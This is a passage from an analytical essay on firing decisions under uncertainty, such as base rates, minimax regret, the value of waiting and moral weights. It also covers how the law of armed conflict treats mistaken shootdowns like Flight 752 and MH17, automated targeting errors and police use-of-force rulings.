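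The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software, which would have suited heavy missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Army had expected such attacks, but the coalition soon controlled the air and filled it with its own planes. After such a change, the automatic mode must require stronger evidence to reach the same probability threshold for firing, because most of the objects that meet the old criteria will be friendly aircraft. Someone has to notice the change in traffic and enter new criteria.

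An overall average can also mislead, because a steeply descending track from a known launch site is much more likely to be a missile than the average track is. Planners can use a separate base rate for such tracks, but if they define the group too narrowly, such as "aircraft leaving this airfield during a gunfight", it may contain so few past cases that the rate is a guess. If they choose the group because of the steep descent, they must not count the descent again as evidence.

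Decision-support systems have the same problem on a larger scale, since they may search a whole population. Suppose 1% of a city's 100,000 adult men are fighters, and software flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 900 fighters and 4,950 other men, so a flagged man has about a 15% chance of being a fighter. An analyst who hears only that the software catches 90% of fighters might think the chance is 90%.

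### Choosing without a probability

On the first night of a war, a crew may have no base rate it trusts. Minimax regret, a criterion the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not need one. It uses calculated regret, which is the loss from the chosen act minus the loss from the act that would have been best in hindsight. The planner finds the largest regret each act could produce, then picks the act whose largest regret is smallest.

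Calculated regret can include probabilities. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* uses regret to analyse a doctor's choice whether to treat, which has the same four outcomes as a crew's choice whether to fire. If a crew averages its regret using the probability of hostility, it gets the same 0.829 threshold, because the loss it subtracts to calculate regret is the same whether it fires or not. Savage's criterion gives a different answer because it depends only on the worst case.

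| | Regret if hostile | Regret if not hostile | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | 0 | 290 | 290 |
| **Hold fire** | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Fire with probability 0.171** | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

If the crew must either fire or hold, minimax regret always favours holding, since holding risks a regret of 60 and firing risks 290. The crew can lower its maximum expected regret by choosing at random. If it fires with probability q, its expected regret is 60 × (1 − q) against a hostile aircraft and 290 × q against a harmless one. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at q = 60 ÷ 350, or about 0.171.

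Choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret can give troubling results. If the unidentified aircraft might be an airliner, the crew always holds fire, even when it is 99% sure of an attack and holding fire would lead to 59 expected deaths, compared with 3 from firing. If the aircraft might instead be a friendly jet carrying two people, the largest regret from firing is only 2 deaths, so the crew shoots at every unidentified jet, even if 99 out of 100 are friendly.

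The randomised version is worse in practice. A crew that used it on 100 tracks, one of them hostile, would shoot down about 17 airliners and kill about 4,900 people, whereas a crew that always held fire would lose 60 sailors. An officer also could not justify a particular launch by citing the evidence, because he might have held fire on the next aircraft given the same evidence.

Randomising makes more sense in the setting economists had in mind. Manski considers a planner who does not know which of two medical treatments works better and can give each to part of the population. Splitting patients between the treatments limits the damage from a wrong choice because the same unknown fact affects every patient. Unidentified aircraft do not share one unknown fact, since one may be a bomber and the next an airliner, so shooting down 17% of them does not protect the crew from being wrong about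 the rest. A crew facing a single aircraft also cannot split its decision, because it must either fire or hold fire.

Minimax regret can take evidence into account. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, applies it to whole policies for responding to data, and measures a policy's regret as the probability of an error times the loss when the error occurs. With the 1-in-20 fault, the policy "fire after three silences" never misses a hostile aircraft but fires on 5.1% of friendly ones, so its regret is 0.051 × 290, or 14.8. Always holding has a regret of 60, so minimax regret now favours firing after three silences. This version uses the IFF replies but still ignores the base rate. If only 1 track in 100 is hostile, firing after three silences leads to an expected 14.6 deaths per track, compared with 0.6 for always holding, so the crew is now reckless rather than overcautious.

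The statistician Herman Chernoff had another objection, which Manski discusses. Adding an option that the crew will not choose can change its choice between the other two. Suppose that the aircraft, if harmless, carries 40 people. Against an attacker, holding fire would lead to 60 deaths, and firing one missile, which might miss, would lead to 25 on average. The largest regrets are 35 for holding and 40 for firing, so a crew that minimizes its largest regret holds. Now suppose the crew could also fire a salvo that would certainly stop an attacker, but whose debris would kill ten people on shore whether or not the aircraft was hostile. Holding fire against an attacker then has a regret of 50, because the salvo would have limited the deaths to ten. The salvo's largest regret is also 50, because it would kill 50 people if the aircraft were harmless. A single missile still has a largest regret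 of 40, so the crew fires one.

Manski replies that breaking this consistency condition matters only if it leaves people worse off. If a minimax-regret choice is unique, no other act does at least as well in every case. This is a fair defence for a planner choosing between treatments, but an officer would find it harder to explain to an inquiry that he launched one missile because launching several had also been an option.

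Savage had lost confidence in minimax rules by the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, which lists them among "ill-founded frequentistic devices". He preferred personal probabilities. Manski thinks that people often cannot supply credible ones, and this is surely true of some crews, who may face a new type of drone or an enemy who changes tactics after learning what makes them fire.

Even then, a crew usually knows something about the base rate. After three silences with the 1-in-20 fault, firing passes the 0.829 threshold only if the base rate was above about 1 in 5, so a crew that can only place the rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 should hold fire. Minimax regret becomes useful when the range of plausible base rates includes the point where the decision changes. For such cases, Manski mentions a compromise that minimises the largest average regret over that range. When no option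 is best in every case, Manski would call the choice "reasonable" but not optimal.

### Paying for time

So far the crew has had to choose between firing and holding fire for good, but before the last useful moment it can also wait or take a less harmful step than firing. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out a standard rule for reviewing answers that may be faulty, under which a review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is greater than the cost of the review divided by the loss it prevents. The same formula works for a ship's precautions, with expected deaths in place of the cost and lives saved in place of the loss. If readying decoys and sending the crew to its stations causes 0.3 expected deaths through accidents and saves 30 lives in an attack, the crew should do it whenever the probability of attack is above 1%. For the Stark's crew, the probability of attack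 could have been far below the threshold for firing and still well above the threshold for sending a warning.

Delay has a price too. Suppose the probability of hostility is 0.85, just above the threshold, and firing now costs 43.5 expected deaths. If the crew waits 15 seconds for one more check, 60% of harmless aircraft will identify themselves and no attacker will. In exchange, the crew loses its chance of a second shot, which adds six expected deaths if the aircraft is hostile. If the aircraft fails the check, the crew fires. The expected loss from waiting is

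(0.15 × 0.40 × 290) + (0.85 × 6) = 22.5

Waiting therefore reduces expected deaths by 21, even though the simple rule already allowed the crew to fire. Waiting would remain worthwhile until it caused about 31 additional deaths if the target was an attacker, roughly half the number the attack would cause if nobody fired.

The threshold should therefore change during the approach, because a single threshold would make crews fire too early. With these figures, the crew should fire before the check only if the probability is above 0.967. After the check, when there is nothing left to wait for, 0.843 is enough. This is slightly higher than 0.829 because the late shot is less likely to stop an attacker.

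Waiting is useful only if something learned in the meantime could change the decision. In the earlier example, a fourth IFF query would leave the probability at 0.17 if the aircraft stayed silent and reduce it to zero if the aircraft answered, and the crew would hold fire either way. The captain of the Vincennes also gained nothing by waiting. A rule should therefore specify what the crew must do with the time, such as take a new altitude reading from a different console. Software can calculate the last useful moment more precisely than a person can, but an automatic mode that waits until then leaves its supervisor no time to stop a mistake.

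The harm from waiting also depends on who or what is at risk. In Brookings' account, Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses recommends "tactical patience", which means accepting more risk to an unmanned system so that it can get a better look at a possible threat. Even when the attack would destroy only an unattended radar, planners should ask what that radar protects. If losing it would leave a town open to the next missile, planners should include the expected deaths in H, after allowing for the chance that another battery could cover the town.

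### What the weights assume

The threshold of 0.829 is based on weighting every death equally, whether the crew causes it or fails to prevent it, and whether the victim is a sailor or a passenger. People who reject either assumption can change the weights without changing the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar adjustment for patients who care more about the harms of treatment than about the disease.

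| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| All deaths count equally | 0.829 |
| A death the crew causes counts double | 0.906 |
| A sailor's death counts half as much as a passenger's | 0.906 |
| Both of these | 0.951 |

The second and third rows are identical because only the ratio between F and H matters. Two planners can therefore agree on 0.906 for different moral reasons. If the people at risk from an attack were civilians in a port, the first planner would keep 0.906, while the second would go back to 0.829.

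Adjusting the weights alone cannot answer Haque's objection that balancing may permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians. With a two-seat jet and 60 sailors at risk, the formula lets the crew fire when the probability that the jet is hostile is only 0.032, so it is almost certainly friendly. Doubling the weight on killing raises this threshold only to 0.063. Haque's separate minimum would let the crew fire only if the probability exceeded both the minimum and the calculated threshold. If the minimum were a bare preponderance of the evidence, as *Deontological Distinction in War* proposes, it would be just over 0.5. This would not change the airliner case, but it would stop the crew from firing on almost every jet that the formula alone would let them attack.

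It is harder to say how much less a sailor's life should count. According to McMahan, the dominant view in the just war tradition requires combatants, up to a point, to accept a greater risk themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians as a side effect. He says people disagree about where that point lies, and he warns against contrived precision in weighing risks when nobody knows the probabilities even approximately. That is a good reason to test several weights. If a track has a probability of 0.97, the crew may fire under every row of the table, so the disagreement doesn't need to be settled first, but at 0.88 whether they may fire depends on which weight is right.

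Deterrence could lower the threshold. A government might argue that holding fire against one attacker encourages others, and add the later victims to H. If it expects 40 more deaths, H becomes 100 and the threshold falls to 0.744. But shooting down an airliner does not deter a bomber, and it may bring reprisals or make friendly pilots afraid to fly near the battery, which would add to F. Estimates of future deterrence are also much easier to inflate than a count of the people aboard a ship. A government that includes such estimates should publish its reasons, or at least show them to someone outside the chain of command, because passengers would bear the extra risk.

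If a crew never fires on aircraft that follow an airline route, an attacker who learns this may start to follow one. Following a route is then weaker evidence that an aircraft is civilian, so the crew should raise its estimate of p, the probability that the aircraft is hostile. It should not also lower the firing threshold for this reason, because that would count the deception twice.

Manski wants society to choose what counts as welfare and researchers to work out what might be true. For air defence, governments would set the weights, while engineers and intelligence officers would estimate fault rates and base rates. A written threshold lets outsiders dispute the weights and the estimates separately, and lets a crew show that it followed the rule, though the rule itself may still be wrong. Suppose a ministry quietly counts foreign passengers at half the value of its own sailors, which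 lowers the threshold from 0.829 to 0.707. A crew that fires at 0.75 has followed its orders, but the ministry still has to justify valuing the passengers at half.

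## Mistakes of fact under the law of armed conflict

No treaty sets a numerical firing threshold, although a ministry can write one, such as 0.829, into its orders. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, specifies what attackers must check and what to assume while they remain unsure. If they still hit the wrong people, lawyers have to decide separately whether anyone committed a crime, whether the state broke the law, and whether it owes the victims reparation, and the answers can differ.

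### Checking the target

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, sets out its most relevant articles. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces must tell civilians from combatants and direct their operations only at military objectives (Article 48). They may not target civilians (Article 51). They may attack a military objective knowing that civilians nearby will die, if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 also requires precautions, including that attackers "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian.

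The checks a crew can feasibly make depend on the time available. A battery crew with sixty seconds cannot send a fighter to look, but it can compare the altitude shown on two consoles. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, find no rule that relaxes the law for targets that will soon be out of reach. A hurried crew therefore has the same duty as any other, but can meet it with fewer checks.

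If the checks leave doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires attackers to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects, but its text concerns things "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them. A missile crew usually has a more basic doubt about what the object is. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) interprets the presumption as protecting any object whose status is in doubt. That seems the better reading for aircraft, since a crew that cannot tell an airliner from a bomber also cannot tell whether the people inside are civilians.

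The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. For years the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contained any presumption of civilian status. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

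Neither version specifies how much doubt is too much. If any doubt were enough, a battery could almost never fire. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said it understood Article 50 to apply only where substantial doubt remained after the commander had assessed the information. The status of an aircraft that has ignored three IFF queries and has a 17% chance of being hostile is plainly in doubt, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about one with a 90% chance. The presumption at least bars a crew from treating silence as proof that an aircraft is hostile, and it is hard to reconcile with the standing instruction on the Vincennes to log every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

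### The reasonable commander

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to destroy houses across northern Norway as they retreated, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. In retrospect the destruction looked unnecessary. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him of this one, because he could "honestly conclude" from the conditions as they appeared to him that the destruction was urgently necessary.

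The original wording of the Rendulic rule could protect a general who was honest but careless. The modern version, which Wood quotes, is stricter because it depends on the "information reasonably available" to commanders when they acted. In Parfit's terms, it moves from the belief-relative standard towards the evidence-relative one. An officer can no longer plead ignorance of something he could easily have looked up.

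People with better information also have stricter duties under the rule. In Wood's example, an infantryman clearing a trench must hold his fire when he can see and hear that an enemy soldier is badly wounded, but the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench need not, because the pilot cannot see or hear this. The crew of a cruiser with airline timetables and a working altitude display likewise has less excuse for a mistake than the crew of a mobile launcher with one small radar.

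In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonable person in the attacker's position, with the attacker's information, could have believed about the target. For expected civilian casualties, it referred to a "reasonably well-informed person". The judges held that an attacker who is in doubt must assume that the target is a civilian, but that at trial the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed otherwise.

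### Whether anyone committed a crime

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact rules out guilt only if it negates the mental element of the crime. Since the relevant crime is intentionally directing an attack at civilians, an officer who honestly believes he is shooting at a bomber has not committed it. Hathaway and Khan point out that this holds even if his belief was unreasonable. A reply in the comments on Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014) explains that a mistake has to be reasonable only when the crime is one of negligence.

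In 2007 one of the court's pre-trial chambers read Article 30 to cover people who knowingly accept a risk, but the appeals chamber later rejected that reading. The court's test for this crime is therefore belief-relative. Such a standard is a poor guide for a crew, but the case for using it to decide who goes to prison is stronger.

Other international courts have convicted defendants under a less strict mental standard. The Galić judges held that someone who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully", but someone who is negligent does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken the same view for decades. An officer is reckless if he goes ahead despite knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. Hathaway and Khan argue that the Rome Statute is stricter because its court is a last resort for the gravest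 crimes, and that the Statute leaves other law as it was. A national court could therefore still convict a reckless attacker. They concede that the case law is inconsistent, and the Yugoslav tribunal, which decided Galić, rejected recklessness as a standard for one form of murder.

The legal scholar Jens Ohlin argues that if accepting a risk to civilians counted as intending to attack them, commanders who act lawfully would be criminals. Commanders often attack a depot knowing that some civilians nearby will die, which the law allows within limits. He would prefer a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a different issue, and they seem to be right, because the commander who bombs the depot accepts that people near the target may die, while a reckless commander accepts that the target itself may be a hospital.

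Time pressure matters here because recklessness requires awareness. Alex Whiting, whom Hathaway and Khan also discuss, thinks the clearest case of recklessness would be a commander who had time to reflect and did not care whether the target was military. A crew with sixty seconds will seldom fit that description, but a crew that fires without sending a query might. An officer who fires at a probability of 0.85 knows there is a 15% chance of killing passengers. Whether he is reckless depends on whether that risk was justifiable, so a criminal court may have to examine the firing threshold and the weights behind it.

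Two cases show how reluctant authorities are to prosecute. In 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge in Serbia just as a train arrived. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing and fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died. The committee that reviewed the attack for the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor could not agree on whether the second shot was reckless, and recommended no investigation. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined sixteen service members but brought no criminal charges, because nobody involved had known that it was a hospital. Without that knowledge they did not meet the Rome Statute's standard for a war crime, but they may still have been reckless.

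### Whether the state broke the law, and what it owes

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that a state is responsible under international law if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The soldiers' state of mind matters only if the obligation refers to it. Soldiers' conduct is attributable to the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

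This helps with the naval cases, in which reviewers treated a ship's information inconsistently. Admiral Crowe may have been right that Captain Rogers could rely on his team. But the petty officer who reported that the aircraft was descending while his console showed it climbing was also acting for the United States. If reading the console correctly was feasible, the country arguably failed to take a required precaution, even though its captain acted reasonably on what he heard.

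A state that breaches its obligations owes full reparation, which can include compensation, restitution and an acknowledgment of the wrong. Without a breach, it generally owes nothing. After an American drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) explained that the law did not require compensation. Governments often make *ex gratia* payments in such cases, as a favour and without admitting liability.

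The law sometimes makes a state pay for harm that was not its fault. Under a 1972 treaty on space objects, a country whose falling satellite hits an airliner in flight must compensate the victims however careful it was. If the same country's missile hits the same airliner through a reasonable mistake, it may owe them nothing. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) lists three ways to treat a state's mistake of fact, one of which would excuse any honest mistake. Strict liability would make the state pay even for a reasonable mistake, as it already must for a satellite. It would also let a government pay without first arguing for years about whether its crew had been careful. The passengers did nothing to cause the attack, so it is hard to see why they should bear the loss from a reasonable error made for the state's benefit.

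### Whether a reasonable mistake breaches distinction

Whether the victims have a claim can therefore depend on whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. If the battery crew makes every feasible check and still shoots down the charter plane, it has complied with Article 57 but has also fired a missile at civilians.

Some scholars think this is a breach, because the Protocol states that civilians shall not be the object of attack and these civilians were. They argue that the drafters included a mental element where they wanted one, as when they made it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". Others reply that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent to do so. Pacholska finds modest support for this view. Israel, New Zealand and the United States read intent into the rule, and in 2017 the English High Court said that the rule prohibits intentional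 attacks on civilians.

Pacholska gives most weight to a 2005 award by the commission that decided claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia. The commission held that destruction by Eritrean shelling was not enough to establish liability without evidence that Eritrea meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. The award supports Pacholska's argument less than it seems to, because a shell that lands on a house near its target is a different kind of accident from a missile that hits what its crew aimed at after the crew misidentified it. The award does not settle the second kind of case.

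After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic asked on EJIL: Talk! how the law treats an air defence officer who destroys a civilian plane after mistaking it for an American cruise missile. According to Hathaway and Khan, he concluded that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the law of armed conflict, but an honest but unreasonable one always does, because an unreasonable attacker must have neglected a feasible precaution. He classed the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 as an honest but unreasonable mistake. The crew believed they were hitting a Yugoslav supply agency, but they were relying on an outdated map, and better checks were available.

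Hathaway and Khan accept much of this, but they note that Milanovic's test resembles negligence and would be too strict for war crimes, though they suggest he may not have meant it for that purpose. Their larger complaint is that lawyers examine each incident by itself. They studied more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria and found the same kinds of error recurring. A single mistaken strike may look reasonable, but a tenth of the same kind looks less so because the state has had nine chances to learn what goes wrong.

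Wood discusses the rule using an example involving an autonomous drone. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city with up to ten civilians inside, and assumes that its military value would justify as many as twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. The drone would kill every soldier but only three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. One could object that the drone breaches the principle of distinction because it targets a cleaner, whereas the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks, and that the commander directs his attack at the command centre whichever weapon he uses. Since the drone kills fewer civilians, Wood concludes that the law would require the commander to choose it.

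The argument is persuasive for that building because the commander knows there is a military objective where he sends the drone. It applies less easily to air defence. A battery in automatic mode monitors airspace that may contain no enemy, and when it hits an airliner, there may be no attack on a real missile to which the passengers' deaths could be incidental. Wood also says that anti-missile systems engage objects that can "by definition" only be hostile. That is true of missiles, but the systems engage tracks, and Patriot units in 2003 fired on friendly aircraft that they had misclassified.

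On balance, Milanovic's reading fits state practice better, but it leaves the innocent victims of a careful crew without a legal claim. Under the other reading, they have a claim because the crew caused a violation, even though it did everything right. Strict liability would let the victims recover compensation without treating the crew's mistake as a violation. Until states accept strict liability, the most important issue in a real case will usually be whether the mistake was reasonable.

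### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American forces. It expected a reply and placed mobile Tor-M1 air defence launchers around Tehran, including one along a routine flight path from the main airport. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain, which all lost citizens or residents, set out what followed in their case at the International Court of Justice, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2023). The commander of the force that operated the launchers later claimed that he had asked for the airspace to be closed but was refused. Iran issued no warning notice to pilots.

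The airline had sent a flight plan for Flight 752, which reached the military and a civil-military coordination centre. The centre authorised the flight at 05:55, and the Boeing 737 took off at 06:12:38. The launcher fired its first missile at 06:14:41 and its second 30 seconds later. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane, then blamed human error. The Iranian commander said that the launcher's operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had fired without the necessary permission.

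Iranian accident investigators later reported that the operator's crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner's direction on the display was off by more than 100 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport could then look like something approaching the city. The operator may therefore have been sincere in his mistake, and the display may have supported it. But a crew that moves a launcher can check its alignment before anything is in the air, so this check did not have to be done in the last minute.

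A Rome Statute charge would probably fail because the operator seems to have believed he was firing at a missile. In a Euronews opinion piece (2020), the lawyer Gabor Rona suggested that attacking without enough precautions could be a war crime. Just Security replied that a failure of precaution is not enough, and that even recklessness would require the operator to know that the plane was probably not military. That test for recklessness seems too strict, because an operator stationed under an airline route can know that he runs a substantial risk of hitting an airliner without believing that he probably will. But no public evidence shows that this operator was aware of such a risk, so Just Security's doubt about a war crime is reasonable.

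The case against the state is much stronger. Just Security argues that Iran and the United States were in an armed conflict that morning and that Iran most likely broke the duty to take precautions, since military commanders must use information from all available sources, including civilian air traffic control. Milanovic thought that the law of armed conflict did not apply between Iran and the states whose people died, but he still found Iran responsible for violating the victims' human rights because its mistake, though honest, was unreasonable. Both analyses count against Iran because the state already had the flight plan.

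Iran's own defence weakens its position. In its application in the International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran denies breaching any treaty but again says that its forces fired in error and without authorisation, "contrary to mandatory military regulations". The lack of authorisation may help the commanders, but the state is still responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. The admission also suggests that the operator skipped a check that might have saved the plane.

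In May 2021 Canada's Ontario Superior Court of Justice found that the shooting was an intentional act of terrorism and held Iran liable, and it later awarded damages to victims' families. Iran did not defend the case, so the judge heard only one side, and the finding is weak evidence that the shooting was not a mistake. No international court has yet decided whether Iran broke the law. The four states' 2023 case relies on the Montreal Convention, which requires governments to prevent and prosecute "unlawful and intentional" attacks on civil aviation. Iran will probably argue that a mistake is not an intentional attack. The states therefore also went to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and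 does not mention intent.

In March 2025 the council rejected Iran's preliminary objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran appealed to the World Court, arguing that the other states had never negotiated in good faith because they wanted it to admit a breach first. The four states filed their written reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026), and the Court has extended the time limits for further written arguments. More than six years after the shooting, the parties to this appeal are still disputing who may hear the case.

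### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. The launcher had come from Russia that day, and its crew fired from territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled. Ukraine had closed the airspace only below 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying at 33,000. The crew probably thought they were shooting at a Ukrainian military transport.

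Hathaway and Khan report that lawyers disagreed. Kevin Jon Heller argued that an honest mistake ruled out a war crime but not ordinary murder. William Burke-White thought the crew had committed a war crime if they skipped basic steps to tell an airliner from a transport. Heller's position on the war crime is easier to defend, since skipping those steps may only be negligence, and even the Galić judges required recklessness. Burke-White's argument is stronger against a state than against the crew.

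In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder for their part in deploying the missile launcher that shot down Flight MH17, and acquitted a fourth. The court accepted that the crew probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but found that this made no difference because they would still have intended to kill the people on board. The mistake would have mattered only if the intended killing had been lawful. Soldiers of a state at war normally have immunity for killing enemy soldiers, but the court found that these men did not.

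Two international bodies have since ruled against Russia. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis*, a decision Russia has appealed to the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violating the passengers' right to life. The judges thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this did not excuse Russia because there was no sign that anyone had taken steps to make sure the target was military.

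| | Did the shooter commit a war crime? | Did the state break the law? | Does it owe reparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful crew hits a charter plane** | No | Disputed | Only if there was a breach |
| **Flight 752** | Probably not | Very likely, but no international ruling yet | Yes, if it broke the law |
| **MH17** | Disputed, but a Dutch court found murder | Yes, according to two bodies | Yes |

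These rulings also suggest that judges consider more than the outcome of an attack. The European court looked for evidence of verification and found none, so its finding of a violation did not rest on the 298 deaths alone. A state that wants to rely on a reasonable mistake therefore has to keep records of what its crew checked.

### When the mistaken belief comes from software

Software does not hold beliefs in the sense that criminal law requires. Wood describes autonomous weapons as executing processes on behalf of the people who deploy them. If a battery in automatic mode hits an airliner, a court has to consider what the commander believed when he switched the mode on. He had no belief about that particular aircraft, but he may have been mistaken about which kinds of aircraft would be in the area or how well the software could tell them apart.

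The belief is easier to identify when a person approves the shot. Pacholska imagines a base whose automated gun can engage people as well as missiles. Villagers fleeing an attack approach at night, carrying machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as a threat. They ignore the lights and audio warnings. The commander asks human sentries to look, and he authorises fire after they confirm that the group seems hostile. Pacholska argues that the commander did not breach the law if no other precaution was feasible, whether the false information came from the software or the sentries. In her second version, a fully autonomous gun fires without such confirmation. She finds that this is a breach and attributes it to the state through the commander who deployed the gun.

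She is right that software should not get a special rule, but the source of a report can still affect how far it is reasonable to rely on it. A commander can ask a sentry what he saw, but to judge a report from software he mostly has to know how often the software is wrong in similar conditions. In the earlier Patriot calculation, the same software's alarms were correct 18% of the time when missiles were rare and 96% of the time when they were common. An officer who trusts a false alarm when missiles are common may be making a reasonable mistake, but the mistake is probably unreasonable if missiles are rare and he has seen the traffic change.

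Decision-support systems raise the same problem but leave more time to check. In the earlier example, software that searched a city for fighters was right about only 15% of the men it flagged. An officer who knows this figure cannot honestly believe that a man is a fighter just because the software flagged him. If he orders a strike without further evidence, he accepts an 85% chance of killing a civilian, which is not a mistake of fact and looks reckless at the least.

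Suppose instead that testers at the defence ministry knew the figure and never passed it on. The officer's belief could then be honest, and perhaps reasonable, so a criminal case against him would be weak. But the testers' knowledge counts as the state's, and the state could have told him, so it would find it difficult to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify the target. Hathaway and Khan leave open whether armed forces must look for such errors and correct them, but their argument about repeated mistakes suggests that armed forces should. States have also promised to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, and continuing to use a system with a known and avoidable fault is hard to reconcile with that promise.

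A government might prefer to call the error a malfunction. Pacholska notes that the law usually excuses a mechanical failure, such as a missile whose steering jams, but she warns against treating every AI error this way. Software that mistakes one airliner in many thousands for a missile may be working as its tests predicted.

Wood's defence of autonomous weapons relies on errors being predictable in this way, but a commander who predicts an error cannot later call it a surprise. Suppose that an automatic mode wrongly fires on one friendly aircraft in 20,000, roughly the Patriot rate in 2003, and that 500 airliners carrying 150 people each cross its area every day. If every shot brings down its target, the commander should expect to destroy an airliner about every 40 days, killing an average of 3.75 people a day. He has to weigh those deaths before he switches the mode on, and if closing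 the airspace or requiring a human check would prevent them, Article 57 gives him a strong reason to take one of those measures first.

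## How far back from the moment of firing to look

Commanders usually decide whether to close the airspace or require a human check hours or days before anyone fires. Reviewers who examine only the last ten seconds will miss these decisions, and may approve a shooting that would look careless if they considered the earlier decisions too. But if they look back far enough, they can find an earlier mistake behind almost any death. Courts have debated how far back to look mostly in cases about police officers, who also sometimes have only seconds to decide whether to kill.

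### Two seconds on a car's doorsill

In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his explanation and injured him before they learned that nothing had happened in the shop. He sued, and in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for split-second judgements in tense and uncertain circumstances. It also held that an officer's good intentions do not make unreasonable force lawful.

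That is an evidence-relative standard, but some lower courts took it to mean that only the moment of firing counted. In the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill. Two seconds later he started shooting into the car, although his head was above the roof and he could not see inside. Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life, and ruled for him. The judge who wrote the appeal ruling added that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if precedent had let him consider the whole encounter.

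The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule. It said that the final moment will often matter most, but that the inquiry has no time limit. Looking further back can help either side. In an earlier case, officers had shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. The Court upheld the shooting because he had just led them on a chase of more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, and was trying to resume it.

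The ruling lets judges use earlier events to work out how a reasonable officer would have understood the threat. The Court did not decide whether an officer who helped create the danger should be judged more harshly for that reason, though Felix's lawyers argued that an officer does not lose the right to defend himself because of an earlier mistake. Both issues arise with the Vincennes. The airline timetable and the civilian traffic at Bandar Abbas should have affected how the crew interpreted a silent aircraft, and the ship's pursuit of the gunboats helped create the emergency.

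In a concurring opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh and three colleagues stressed how few good options Felix had. He could have let Barnes go, chased him, shot at the tyres or jumped on the car, and each was risky. Police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. Kavanaugh also pointed out that a driver who flees over a minor offence may be hiding something much worse, but he did not estimate how often this happens. Without some idea of the base rate, an officer cannot tell whether it is safer to let the driver go.

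### Gibraltar and Stockwell

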